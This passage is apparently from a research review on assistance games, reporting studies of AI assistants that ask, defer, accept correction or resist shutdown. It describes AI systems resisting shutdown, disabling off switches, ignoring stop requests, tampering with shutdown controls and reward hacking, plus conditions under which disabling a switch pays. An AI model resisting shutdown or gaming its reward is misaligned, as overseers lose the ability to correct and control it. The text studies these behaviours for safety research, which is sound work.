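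On new pictures, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the missing details and the trained model 78.2 per cent, with the same number of questions. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained model 13.6 per cent, so the improvement came from the conversation, not from better guessing.

The researchers trained another version with an impatient user, who could stop answering at any point. They expected it to learn to ask the most important questions first. But when tested with impatient users, it recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, compared with 69.1 per cent for the version trained with a patient user, so this training brought no clear advantage.

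Neither version learned when to stop asking questions. During training, the assistant had to ask exactly one question per missing detail, or continue until the user gave up, and there was no penalty for asking. When later tests let the assistant decide when to stop, it generally stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The training rewarded the result, as an assistance game should, but left out one of the game's main decisions, which is whether to ask or act.

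The training did carry over to people. In a study with 76 participants, each person tried to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph and could stop answering questions at any time. They answered 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds on average instead of 534. The final descriptions also improved about twice as much over the participants' original requests, by 0.035 compared with 0.018 on a measure of similarity to the full description, though both gains are small on a scale whose maximum is 1. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so it needed fewer of them partly because it put more into each one. As in the building study, participants could see the target throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

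### Inferring the goal without asking

An assistant can also learn about a goal by watching, as AssistanceZero does. AssistanceZero's goal head learned from the correct house plans, but for most human activity nobody has recorded what the person was trying to do. *MindZero* presents a way to train a language model for this without such records. The model watches someone's actions and writes several hypotheses about the goal, each with a probability q. Its reward is

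sum over hypotheses of q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − sum of q × log q

The first part rewards goals that are likely in themselves and would make the actions likely. A planning program or another language model estimates both probabilities. The second part is the entropy of the model's belief, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several goals.

For a given set of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the model's probabilities follow Bayes' rule. Suppose that the prior times the probability of the actions is 0.3 for setting the table and 0.1 for loading the dishwasher. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, for a reward of −0.92. Putting all the probability on setting the table gives a reward of −1.20. Without the entropy term, certainty would score better than the correct belief, so training would push the model to commit to one hypothesis too early.

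A Qwen3-4B model trained with the full reward let a separate helper program speed up simulated household tasks by 19.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the same model before training. The gain fell to 5.2 per cent without the entropy term and to 10.3 per cent with only one hypothesis at a time. Removing the prior reduced the gain only to 17.0 per cent, but it let the model exploit the reward by claiming that the person wanted every object in the house, which would explain almost any action.

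Larger general-purpose models did well in the household environment without this training, with Gemini 3 Flash achieving a gain of 17.7 per cent. In a simpler grid world, though, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 gave no speedup, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction. Trained versions of two small Qwen models achieved speedups of 23.0 and 24.5 per cent in the grid world.

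*MindZero* trains only the part of an assistant that forms beliefs. Other programs decide how to help, and the model can't ask questions, so the training doesn't solve an assistance game or reward asking. But the network does learn to stay uncertain while the evidence is mixed, which deference requires.

### When vague questions earn the reward

A model's belief about the user's goal can also be used to reward it for asking questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. The reward for a question is how much the reply raises the model's log-probability of the user's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal, and the reward for not asking is zero.

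In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes and pay with a gift card. Asking her to confirm that she still wants the shoes lowers the average from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how she wants to pay raises it from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

In early experiments, the model learned an easier way to earn the reward, which was to repeatedly ask vague questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated user had instructions to be cooperative and reveal its request gradually, so it answered each question with the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. It is also roughly what the theory predicts, since asking vague questions is a good response to a user who answers them so well. The fault was in the human model, so they trained with a stricter simulated user, which answered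 vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

They then tested the trained model with five customer-service agents and the ordinary simulated user. The agents completed 23.6 per cent of tasks on average with no help, 23.0 per cent when an untrained Qwen3-8B asked the questions, and 27.3 per cent with the trained model. The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task, compared with 2.6 for the untrained one. Most of the gain came from only 50 airline tasks, so its size is uncertain. Asking questions also had little room to improve results, at least with the weakest agents. One agent completed 15.4 per cent of tasks without help and only 18 per cent when the user explained everything at the start, so most of its failures were not caused by missing information.

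This system rewards the model for asking questions, so it doesn't solve an assistance game. The model gets its reward as soon as the reply makes the true goal more likely, whether or not the agent can use the information. In an assistance game, a question has value only to the extent that it improves the result. The reward and this value are often close, because the true goal in these tasks consists mostly of details the agent needs. They would differ if the user's goal included many details that don't affect what the agent should do.

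### Which simulated users produce helpful assistants?

Making the simulated user stricter prevents one unwanted behavior but doesn't necessarily make the simulation more like a person. The recipe's suggested simulator is a language model instructed to play the user, with optional further training on real conversations. In the user study by Suh and colleagues, described earlier, whether people preferred the trained assistant to the original model depended on this further training.

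Their training follows the recipe closely. A Qwen2.5-3B model converses for up to five rounds with a simulated user who has a goal taken from a real conversation. Two judges who know the goal then score the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and GRPO adjusts the assistant. Only the simulated user differs between training runs. The next table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original model on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points.

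| Simulated user in training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Instructed to play a user | 55.4% |
| The same, but starting from a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Instructed to play a user with a particular personality | 61.3% |
| The same, with a larger and newer model | 63.3% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| The same, with a larger model | 75.0% |

Making the instructed user simulator more realistic helped, but using a larger model for it made no statistically significant difference. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without behaving more like a real user. A larger model did help when the simulator was trained on real messages, probably because it can imitate people more accurately. Similarly, in Minecraft, assistants trained with human models based on recorded play were better than those trained with models that only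 maximised reward.

The choice of simulated user mattered most for open-ended work. In creative writing, the assistant trained with the more realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the benchmark's requirements than the one trained with the basic instructed user. In mathematics and programming, where a request usually has a correct answer, the two assistants did about equally well.

Of the studies that train a language model, Suh and colleagues' comes closest to the full assistance game. The goal is hidden, the conversation has several rounds, and the reward depends on how well the assistant served the goal, not on any particular behaviour such as asking, so the assistant is free to find its own way to help. The measured improvements were mostly in the answers, which became clearer and more specific, and participants described the assistant as more personal and better organised.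 An assistant can score higher in this game by writing a fuller first draft that covers more of what the user might want, much as Gemini did with its list of Santas. Training on the full game therefore doesn't guarantee that an assistant will learn to consult the user, even though the game gives it a reason to.

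## Did any trained assistant learn to accept correction or shutdown?

Assistants trained on assistance games have learned to wait for information, ask for it, and change what they do when a person undoes their work. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an assistant would let a person switch it off.

These behaviours are easy to confuse because the off-switch game combines them in a single move. An assistant that defers in that game holds back, tells the human what it proposes, abides by the answer and leaves the switch working. In a longer game, it could do some of these things without the others, such as asking which door someone wants but continuing to build after being told to stop.

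| Behaviour | What the assistant does | Evidence from assistants trained on these games |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Puts off an action until it knows more | Laidlaw and colleagues show one watching the human outline a foundation before digging it out |
| Asking | Acts to get information from the human | Woodward and colleagues' assistant sought out signals from its partner, and several language models learned to ask questions |
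| Accepting a correction | Changes course after the human undoes or rejects its work | AssistanceZero removed further blocks after the human broke one or two |
| Leaving the human able to stop it | Keeps the means of stopping it intact and obeys when the human uses them | None found |

The evidence is strongest that assistants learn to ask questions, because researchers have counted the questions and measured how much they improved the result. The evidence that assistants learn to wait is an illustration from the building game. An assistant that starts digging once it sees the outline may have been holding back, or it may not have known where to dig.

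The last behaviour matters most for safety, and it involves more than leaving the off switch intact. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use bypassing the human to represent preventing her, "by whatever means", from switching the machine off. An assistant that rushed to finish before anyone could react would be preventing the human from stopping it, even if it never touched the switch.

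### What AssistanceZero does when corrected

In the example Laidlaw and colleagues published, the assistant builds the walls of a house too tall. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then breaks the others. Participants in the human study saw the same behavior. Nobody programmed this response, and the human had no way to explain what was wrong.

The assistant's belief about the house can explain why it clears a row after a person breaks one block. Suppose the walls are either three or four blocks high, and the assistant gives four a probability of 60 per cent and builds a fourth row. Suppose also that the probability of a person's next action being to break a particular block in that row is 5 per cent if the row is wrong and 0.1 per cent, by a slip, if it is right. If she breaks that block, the probability that the row is wrong rises from 40 per cent to (0.4 × 0.05)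 / (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.001), or about 97 per cent, by Bayes' rule. If the reward for breaking a block is +1 when the row is wrong and −1 when it is right, the expected reward for breaking another block rises from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.97 − 0.03 = +0.94, so the assistant clears the row.

The correction works here as evidence about the goal, just as a newly placed block would, and has no special authority. If the assistant had started out 99.99 per cent sure of the fourth row, the same calculation would leave only a 0.5 per cent chance that the row was wrong. The assistant would then do best to put back the block that the human had just broken. In the published example, one human action was enough to change AssistanceZero's belief. The example doesn't show how often this happens, or what the assistant does when it is nearly certain and the human disagrees.

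The assistant also loses nothing by accepting such a correction. When the human breaks a wrong block, both players gain a point, and the assistant goes on playing with better information. A shutdown would end its part in the game, but the building game has no off switch for the human to press or the assistant to disable. The assistant wouldn't gain anything by resisting her either, since it gets as many points for her correct actions as for its own.

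That last safeguard depends on the shared reward. In some of their PPO experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues instead rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this might give the assistant a reason to keep the human from acting so that it could do the work itself. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks and both players build at the same speed. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets 100 points whoever places them. If only its own blocks count, it gets 50 when the human works and 100 when she can't. It could stop her by walling her in or standing where she needs to build.

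The PPO assistants trained this way never became good builders, so the warning remains a prediction. Rewarding an assistant only for its own actions turns the human from a partner into a competitor, but designers have an ordinary reason to do it, since it gives a clearer training signal.

### A shutdown test for the building game

The building game could be adapted to test for the missing behaviour, accepting correction or shutdown. The design below is a proposal, and no one is known to have run it.

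The human would get a stop action, and the assistant would get an action that disables it for a small point penalty. Some of the assistant's work would also have to be permanent, because otherwise the human would have little reason to stop it. For example, the assistant might be able to lay a whole floor of permanent blocks, worth 10 points if the floor belongs in the house and −12 if it doesn't. Laying the floor would take a few steps, during which the human could stop the assistant.

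Pressing stop should cancel only the floor, at least in the first version. Freedman and Gleave's 100-round example showed that an assistant has a separate reason to resist if one refusal also ends all its later work.

Let p be the assistant's probability that the floor belongs, and let e be the human's error rate, meaning how often she stops a good floor or allows a bad one. If the assistant leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is

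10p(1 − e) − 12(1 − p)e

If it disables the switch at a cost of 0.5 and lays the floor regardless, its expected reward is

10p − 12(1 − p) − 0.5

Setting the two equal gives the error rate at which an ideal assistant would start to disable the switch:

| Assistant's probability that the floor belongs | Disabling pays if the human errs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 49% of the time |
| 90% | 17% of the time |
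| 99% | 6% of the time |

Researchers could vary the belief by offering the floor earlier or later in the game, when the human has revealed less or more of the plan, and vary the error rate by changing the simulated human. AssistanceZero is unusually well suited to this test because its goal head outputs its belief as probabilities. If an assistant disabled the switch, researchers could use those probabilities to check something its behaviour alone would not show, which is whether it was wrongly confident about the house or had learned to resist even when its own belief favoured deferring.

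The test would also need conditions in which disabling the switch is the better choice. If the human chooses by coin toss and the assistant is 90 per cent sure, disabling the switch is worth 7.3 points and leaving it alone is worth 3.9. An assistant that never disables the switch even then may not have discovered what disabling it does, so its restraint in the other conditions would be poor evidence of deference.

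### The Oversight Game

The system in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to training an assistant on something like the off-switch game. It adds a second decision to an AI agent whose behaviour is fixed. At every step the agent proposes an action, and the assistant either goes ahead ("play") or defers ("ask"). At the same time, the human either lets things run ("trust") or pays attention ("oversee"). The human can change or stop the action only if the assistant asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes through.

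In Overman and Bayati's game, the human can't overrule an assistant that chooses to play. They designed it this way to study what would make an assistant defer when nothing forces it to. The off-switch game is a special case with a single decision, where the human always oversees and either permits the action or shuts the system down.

Both players receive the same reward. They lose points if an unsafe action goes through, and a few whenever the assistant asks or the human oversees. The best joint policy is to ask and oversee where the expected harm exceeds the penalty for asking and overseeing, and to play and trust everywhere else.

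Overman and Bayati first tried this in a small grid world. After the agent had learned an efficient route to a target, they put lava across it in three places. The simulated human knew which moves were dangerous but not which were useful, so it corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair reached the target without touching the lava, and each player intervened on 28 per cent of steps, down from about half. The policies were tables of numbers with one entry per situation, not neural networks.

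The main experiment used language models. Overman and Bayati took 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an AI agent follows vague instructions using tools such as email or a bank account. They had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a sequence of about ten steps, of which around two were risky. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, then learned to play the assistant and the human in the game. At each step, each copy saw a description of the step and replied with one word. The copies trained separately on the shared reward, using 114 scenarios, and the other 30 served as a test.

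In one scenario, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't make clear who counts as invited or when the access should end. If the agent acts alone, it has an 80 per cent chance of a 40-point penalty on the guest list and a 75 per cent chance of the same penalty on the end time. Finishing the task earns up to 30 points, and a task that the human halts still earns 6. Asking and overseeing each deduct 3 points.

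| Strategy in the smart-lock scenario | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask | −32 |
| Ask at every step | about −18 |
| Ask only at the two risky steps | about 11 to 13 |

Overman and Bayati compared the trained models only with these worked values and with the models' behaviour before training, and didn't train a rival system. The next table gives averages over ten training runs.

| | Before training | After training |
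|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks at risky steps | about 85% | 99.4% |
| Human player oversees at risky steps | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Assistant asks at safe steps | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Human player oversees at safe steps | 40–50% | 2.7% |
| Reward on test scenarios | about −20 | +8.4 |

The assistant learned to defer almost exactly where the designers wanted, in scenarios it had not trained on. In every run it asked at 97.9 per cent or more of the risky steps, though it could always have gone ahead. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a large language model to hand over decisions selectively.

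Mostly, however, the model learned to ask less. In a task with two risky steps and eight safe ones, the untrained model would have asked about five times and the trained one about twice. Even before training, the model tended to ask at risky steps, and its instructions were to ask when a task was ambiguous or an action could be irreversible. The step descriptions also helped. For example, the description for the lock's end time stated that the user had given none, which an assistant in real use would have to notice for itself.

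The reason for deferring also differs from that in the off-switch game, because no hidden goal determines the reward. The designers specify what counts as unsafe, penalize it, and deduct reward for asking. Overman and Bayati state explicitly that deference in their framework comes from this learned reward structure, not from uncertainty about the human's preferences.

This kind of deference depends on the penalties for asking and overseeing. When Overman and Bayati gave the assistant a small penalty for asking and the human a large one for overseeing in the grid world, the assistant asked on about 40 per cent of steps and the human oversaw on about 32 per cent. They also prove that, under certain conditions, if the assistant raises its own reward by acting alone more often, the human does at least as well as before. With a shared reward this holds automatically, but it protects people only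 from harms that the reward includes. If the designers leave out a harm, the assistant has no reason to ask about it. An assistant in an assistance game could still have a reason to ask, since it might be unsure whether the human would object.

The human player was also a language model, trained alongside the assistant until the two agreed on which steps needed attention. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers, who get tired and distracted, to future work.

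### Agents that can disable the switch

An assistant in the Oversight Game can decline to ask, but it can't tamper with the human's controls. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) studied agents that could tamper with them. To reach a target in a grid world, an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, but it can press a button elsewhere that prevents such requests. Agents trained by standard methods learned to resist shutdown even in this simple setting.

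The obvious remedies create new problems. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse a request, its best plan is to take a detour to press the button first. If the designer rewards the agent for accepting shutdown, its best plan is to loop back over the tile until a request comes.

Hudson changes the reward differently. The agent may refuse any request without penalty, so pressing the button only wastes time. Each action earns the reward the agent could expect if it refused, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose that going straight to the target and refusing requests is worth 9, while pressing the button first is worth 8 because of the detour. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and accepting requests earns 9.1, and pressing the button earns at most 8.1. The agent must also consider only its immediate reward, or it would still have a reason to avoid shutdown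 to collect later rewards. In the grid-world experiments, agents trained with this reward accepted shutdown.

This is the most direct test of the fourth behaviour in a trained agent, but the agent wasn't playing an assistance game. It knew its goal from the start and learned nothing about anyone's wishes from the request. Hudson presents this as an advantage, because the method works for nearly any goal, while the off-switch argument applies only to a machine that is already trying to do what the human wants. Because the method is a substitute for the off-switch argument, the experiment doesn't test that part of the theory of assistance games.

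*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes another simulation, in which a learner can gain by removing its supervisor. A "child" earns reward for its own activities and for caring, and a "mother" can interrupt it. In one experiment the child could switch her off. The paper predicts that it will do so when the reward for care falls below about 0.82 times the reward for its own activities. When the reward for its own activities was set high, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of every condition labelled "STOP", and almost never in the conditions that used correction. The reward for care protected the mother only if it grew along with the child's other rewards.

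*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents, each of which chooses between acting and accepting human supervision. In some cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational, the opposite of what happens with one agent. These strategies were computed, and no agents were trained. Along with Hudson's grid world and the Oversight Game, this seems to be the closest published work to a shutdown test of an agent trained on an assistance game. No such test has turned up.

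### Shutdown tests of frontier models

Researchers have run many more shutdown tests on general-purpose language models. Their developers aren't known to have trained them on assistance games, so the results don't directly test the theory. They do show how models trained with current methods respond to shutdown, and what a good test has to control for.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests partway through recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, then had seven models respond, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of the time. They also ran a smaller test in which the agent could not check the source, and another in which they hid a stop request, which the agent should ignore,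 in a file or query result that it read while working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
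| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low refusal rate can therefore mean different things. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when asked, but it also stopped for most requests that anyone could have planted. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped every time it could check the signature and was much more reluctant to stop when it couldn't. An ideal assistant in the off-switch game would behave rather like Fable 5, since a request is worth obeying only if it is evidence of what the human wants. But a model trained just to distrust unverified instructions would do the same, so the behaviour doesn't show why Fable 5 acts this way.

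In the tests based on real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the responses that failed to comply came after the agent had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the source doesn't explain every failure. Some agents said they wanted to finish or submit their work first. In most failures on the two benchmarks, the agent issued its next command, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

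These tests start when the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to testing whether agents try to prevent shutdown. Each of their seven tasks has an approved procedure and a forbidden shortcut, and in some of them the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that would shut down the agent's machine or its training run. They worded the tasks carefully because an analysis of an earlier, widely reported experiment had traced much of its shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions.

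Across ten models, 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent) involved a shortcut, including runs on tasks unrelated to shutdown. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate from 2 to 18 per cent. When the models had permission to take the shortcut, they took it less often if it no longer helped with the task. An assistant may therefore look more deferential than it is if it is tested only where it can finish its work without resisting. For this reason, the proposed building test has to give the assistant something to gain by disabling the switch.

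## Does a trained network keep the uncertainty that deference depends on?

The argument for deference assumes an assistant that is uncertain about the goal and acts on that uncertainty. Rohin Shah, whose 2020 paper set out the advantages of assistance games, doubts that deep learning will reliably produce such an assistant. Shah describes training as a search through a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well. The resulting program does the reasoning, and designers can constrain it only through its behaviour on the training examples, where many programs would do equally well. Some would track what the human might want and narrow it down by watching, while others would arrive at the same actions in some other way.

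Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning, because designers could then build in uncertainty about the goal. Shah also expected advanced AI to arrive before anyone had good ways to represent probabilities over very large sets of goals. AssistanceZero weakens this second objection, because its goal head handles 10⁴⁰⁰ possible house plans. But the main objection, about explicit planning, still applies because the network learns both to predict the goal and to choose actions.

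### The game, the planner and the network

The plan in the building game is hidden, so a good player has to deal with uncertainty, but the rules don't determine how. AssistanceZero's tree search handles that uncertainty explicitly by planning with the goal head's probabilities. The policy head learns to copy the search's choices, which it can do without using the goal head's output.

The difference matters when the penalty for a mistake changes. When a right block gains 1 point and a wrong block loses 1, a planner that looks one step ahead places a block with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and so does a network that imitates the planner. If the penalty rises to 10 points, the planner, given the new reward, calculates an expected score of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 and does not place the block. The network learned under the old penalty, and nothing in its training would make it behave differently.

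### Removing parts of AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, which gives some evidence about what the assistant's actions depend on. The first two rows below come from the 1,000-game test, and the others come from a separate comparison with wider margins of error.

| Version | House completed | Human's placing and breaking actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
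|---|---|---|---|
| With search during play | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |
| Without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% ± 1.3 |
| Full method, separate comparison | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| No penalty for unstable goal predictions | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

Switching off the search during play made no measurable difference. The assistant can therefore act well without explicitly calculating from the goal head's probabilities, at least in familiar kinds of house and with the human model it trained with. But the search ran only 20 simulations per action, as in the human study, and relied on the policy head to pick which actions to try. A larger search or a less familiar kind of house might have revealed a difference. The policy head may also still take uncertainty into account, since it learned from a search that did.

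The network without memory contributed nothing. It could still see every block on the grid and who last changed each location, so helping must depend on information missing from this snapshot, such as the order in which the human worked. This result is consistent with a network that builds up a belief over the game, but also with one that only remembers which part of the house the human is working on and continues it.

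The last row concerns the quality of the belief. Without the penalty that keeps the goal head from overfitting to recent houses, the assistant's share fell from 25.2 to 18.1 per cent. This 7.1-point drop is barely larger than its margin of error of about 6.9 points. If the effect is real, better goal predictions during training make the assistant more helpful. But the search uses those predictions to choose the actions that the policy head copies, so this could happen even if the policy head never used a belief of its own.

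### Having a belief and acting on it

Small networks can learn to reason in the way the safety argument requires. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on 14 simple tasks, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The networks learned to behave almost exactly like ideal Bayesian players, and their internal states corresponded closely to the running tallies that an ideal player would keep. Those tasks lasted 20 steps and had known solutions. The building game is far longer and has no known solution, so nobody can check in the same way whether a network trained on it reasons like an ideal Bayesian player.

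There is also a theoretical reason to expect some of this structure. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with good odds. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly on at least one. Good average performance therefore requires a memory that separates such histories, which rules out many of the alternative programs that worry Shah. However, the theorem covers only distinctions that the tasks test. An assistant that never had a reason to distinguish 90 per cent from 99.9 per cent may not do so, and the decision to defer can depend on that difference.

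AssistanceZero's network certainly contains some information about the goal. All four heads take the same 64 numbers for each location as input, and the goal head needs only two small layers to turn them into predictions. The policy head could use the same information, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Language models can hold a belief that they hardly use. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had learned to recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences. The version that had learned to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant made the Bayesian recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version that had learned from the user's actual choices. The researchers could read an estimate of the user's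 preferences from the internal activity of both models, though the first model's was more accurate.

They then altered this internal estimate and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new estimate called for it. The first model scored 77 per cent. The second scored 52 per cent, which is close to chance. AssistanceZero's policy head is more like the first model than the second, because it also learned by copying a planner. This is encouraging, but even the first model only partly used its estimate.

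A network can also learn to copy a planner's actions without learning its reasoning. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that asks a user to compare films and then recommends one. When the model copied only the questions and recommendations, it chose the user's favourite of the available films 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the program. Its questions drew out much of the information it needed, but it couldn't use the answers to make a good recommendation. When it also learned to write out the program's estimate of the user's tastes, its success rate rose to 34.5 per cent.

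In another task, the model had to discover how hidden circuits responded to different inputs. Writing out the belief made almost no difference there (92.7 per cent success against 92.0), because the replies to the model's questions already contained most of the answer. Imitation seems most likely to lose the belief when choosing well requires a calculation that the planner's actions don't reveal, and deciding whether to defer requires such a calculation.

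### Calibration on unfamiliar goals

An assistant that acts on its belief still needs that belief to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, if the goal head gives each of many blocks a 70 per cent chance of being in the plan, about 70 per cent of them should be in it. Laidlaw and colleagues report how much the assistant helped, but not how well calibrated its predictions were.

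Suppose an action is worth +10 if it is good and −12 if it is bad, and the assistant can first ask a human who is always right, which lowers its reward by 0.5. If the assistant gives the action a probability p of being good, asking is worth 12 × (1 − p) − 0.5 more than acting alone, so it should ask unless p is above about 96 per cent. Now suppose that on an unfamiliar kind of task, the assistant is 97 per cent sure but right only 70 per cent of the time. It acts alone and gets an average reward of 3.4, when asking would have given it 6.5. Too little confidence would do much less harm here, because a needless question lowers the reward by only 0.5.

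Ordinary reward does little to prevent overconfidence. An assistant that looks one step ahead in the building game should place a block whether the chance that it is correct is 60 or 99 per cent, so it loses no reward by confusing the two. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made language models' calibration worse when it rewarded only correct answers. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities improved calibration, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, while accuracy stayed high.

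AssistanceZero's training already penalizes the goal head for inaccurate probabilities, but only on one collection of houses and with one human model. The test houses came from the same collection, so the results don't show how confident the goal head would be if someone started building a bridge. The penalty also doesn't make the policy head use the probabilities correctly.

Predictions that are calibrated for single blocks can still mislead the assistant about a larger decision. Suppose a ten-block beam has a 60 per cent chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong, with each block worth +1 or −1. Building it is worth 2 on average. Letting a faultless human accept or reject the whole beam is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the value of deference is 4. But the goal head can represent this only as ten separate 60 per cent chances. An assistant that treated those chances as independent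 would put the value of deference at about 0.5, because a beam with many wrong blocks would seem unlikely. AssistanceZero's search can avoid this mistake by simulating the human's next action and updating all ten predictions together, which the policy head alone does not do.

### Keeping the belief explicit

One reply to Shah is to keep the planner running when people use the assistant, instead of relying on a network that has learned to imitate it. If the stakes change, a designer can change the rewards in the planner's calculation. People can also compare the planner's beliefs about the human's goal with what the human turns out to want. But in a game as large as this one, those beliefs still come from a learned network, so the planner will repeat that network's mistakes. The planner also can't consider a goal that its designers gave it no way to represent.

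Explicit planning also takes more computation. This is why AssistanceZero had to search less in live games and why REVOIR used much more text than ordinary prompting. Since search made the building assistant no more helpful in ordinary play, a developer interested only in helpfulness would probably remove the search.

A less demanding option is to give the network a dedicated place to store its belief. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a network whose memory consists of an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. The part of the network that chooses actions has to read both. The memory stays the same size however long the task lasts. But the network learns what to store there, so the value labelled "uncertainty" may not measure it accurately.

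Written beliefs, like those of the model that Li and colleagues trained, are easier for people to inspect, but errors in them can persist. In about 2 per cent of its word-guessing games, the model mistakenly dropped the secret word from its list of candidates, then repeated the same wrong guess until its turns ran out. The list contained no measure of confidence that might have led the model to reconsider. An assistant that had wrongly ruled out the human's real goal could likewise keep making the same mistake after being corrected. The model's skill also didn't transfer to new kinds of task, as versions trained on two of the three kinds did no better than the original model on the third.

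### How to test for a preserved belief

A good score on a deference test would be weak evidence if the assistant had trained on similar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas resembling those in their test. In these dilemmas, a model could misbehave to pursue its goal or avoid shutdown. With enough of this training, misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to about 1 per cent, but separate audits showed no matching improvement. Training on conversations in which the model gave users reasoned advice about their own dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test just as much, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and led to better audit results. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to new situations, but researchers have to test for that separately.

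The simplest check for AssistanceZero would be to compare the goal head's probabilities with the actual plans for unfamiliar kinds of building. This would measure how well calibrated the probabilities are, but not whether the assistant's actions depend on them.

Varying the stakes would test whether a trained network keeps this uncertainty. Nayebi proves that an agent's choice between two bets may not reveal how likely it thinks an event is, even if it always picks the better bet, because beliefs of 60 and 90 per cent can lead to the same choice. Having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known probabilities of winning does reveal it. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced probabilities, and an agent that always chooses the better bet, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

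Researchers could test deference by varying how much harm a bad action would do. If asking a human who always answers correctly loses the assistant 0.5 points, an assistant that is 90 per cent sure that an action is good should start asking once the potential harm exceeds 5 points, and one that is 99 per cent sure should wait until it exceeds 50. The assistant would need to observe the size of the harm and to have trained on a range of sizes, and the test should use sizes that weren't in its training. Researchers could then calculate the probability the assistant acts on from the harm at which it starts asking, and compare that probability with the goal head's prediction.

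They could also change the belief directly, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did. They would alter the numbers that the heads share until the goal head's confidence in part of the plan fell from 99 to 60 per cent, then check whether the assistant became more willing to ask. If the prediction changed but the behaviour didn't, the network's belief about the goal would play no part in its decision to defer.

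## Does the reason to defer weaken as the assistant learns and sees more?

The off-switch game's guarantee assumes that the human never makes mistakes. If she sometimes does, an assistant with accurate beliefs can become confident enough to earn more by acting alone than by letting her decide.

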